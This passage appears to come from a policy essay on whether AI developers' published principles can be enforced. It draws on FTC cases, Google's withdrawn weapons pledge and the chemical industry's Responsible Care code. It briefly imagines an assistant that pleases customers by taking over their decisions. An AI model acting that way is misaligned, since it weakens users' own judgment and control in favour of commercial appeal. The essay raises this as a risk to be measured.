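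The FTC has punished broken promises before. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it, and the company accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC did not fine Facebook for the first broken promise because it generally cannot seek a fine for a first deceptive practice, and it could impose a large penalty only once an order was in place.

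AI developers' texts would be harder to use this way, because most of them describe hopes. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short, and according to Hennis, Microsoft calls its code a north star, not a guarantee of present performance. A regulator would have a stronger case over a statement of fact. If a developer falsely announced that it tested every model for excessive reliance before release, the regulator would not need to decide how much reliance was too much. A developer would also be open to a case if it advertised its assistant as protecting users' judgment while its own tests showed the opposite. A legal duty of loyalty would apply regardless of what the developer had said.

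Developers can also change their promises at any time. Google announced in 2018 that it would not build AI for weapons, and removed that pledge from its principles in February 2025. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec, so outsiders can at least see what has changed. A customer could go further and write a particular version into its contract, with notice of any revision and a right to end the contract if the developer weakened the text.

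Competition may make such revisions more tempting. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft released its draft while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development. Restraint is easy to promise at such a moment, but a developer that keeps the promise will lose business if customers prefer a rival's assistant that simply does the work.

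### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies made comparable promises after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow it. The code covered pollution, accidents and relations with nearby communities. For at least the code's first decade, the association did not require verification by anyone outside the industry or expel members that fell short.

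*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) matched members' plants with similar plants owned by other firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme. Companies chose whether to join, so hidden differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but neither study supports the idea that signing the code made companies cleaner. The association later required members to get outside certification.

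One explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it cut pollution, so the worst polluters had the most to gain from joining. An AI developer could similarly win customers with a well-written constitution and a model that pleases them by taking over their decisions. The comparison is inexact because developers wrote their own texts and train their models on some of them, whereas a chemical company had to get thousands of employees to change how they worked.

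Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a separate law required plants to report how much of each listed chemical they released. AI developers have no similar obligation to report on reliance. A regulator could make them publish each new version's answers to standard advice questions, including the hiring request. It could also ask for yearly counts, from real business conversations, of how often users tried to hand over a whole class of decisions and how often the assistant suggested keeping a person involved. Sharma and colleagues have shown that a developer can study more than a million conversations while preserving privacy.
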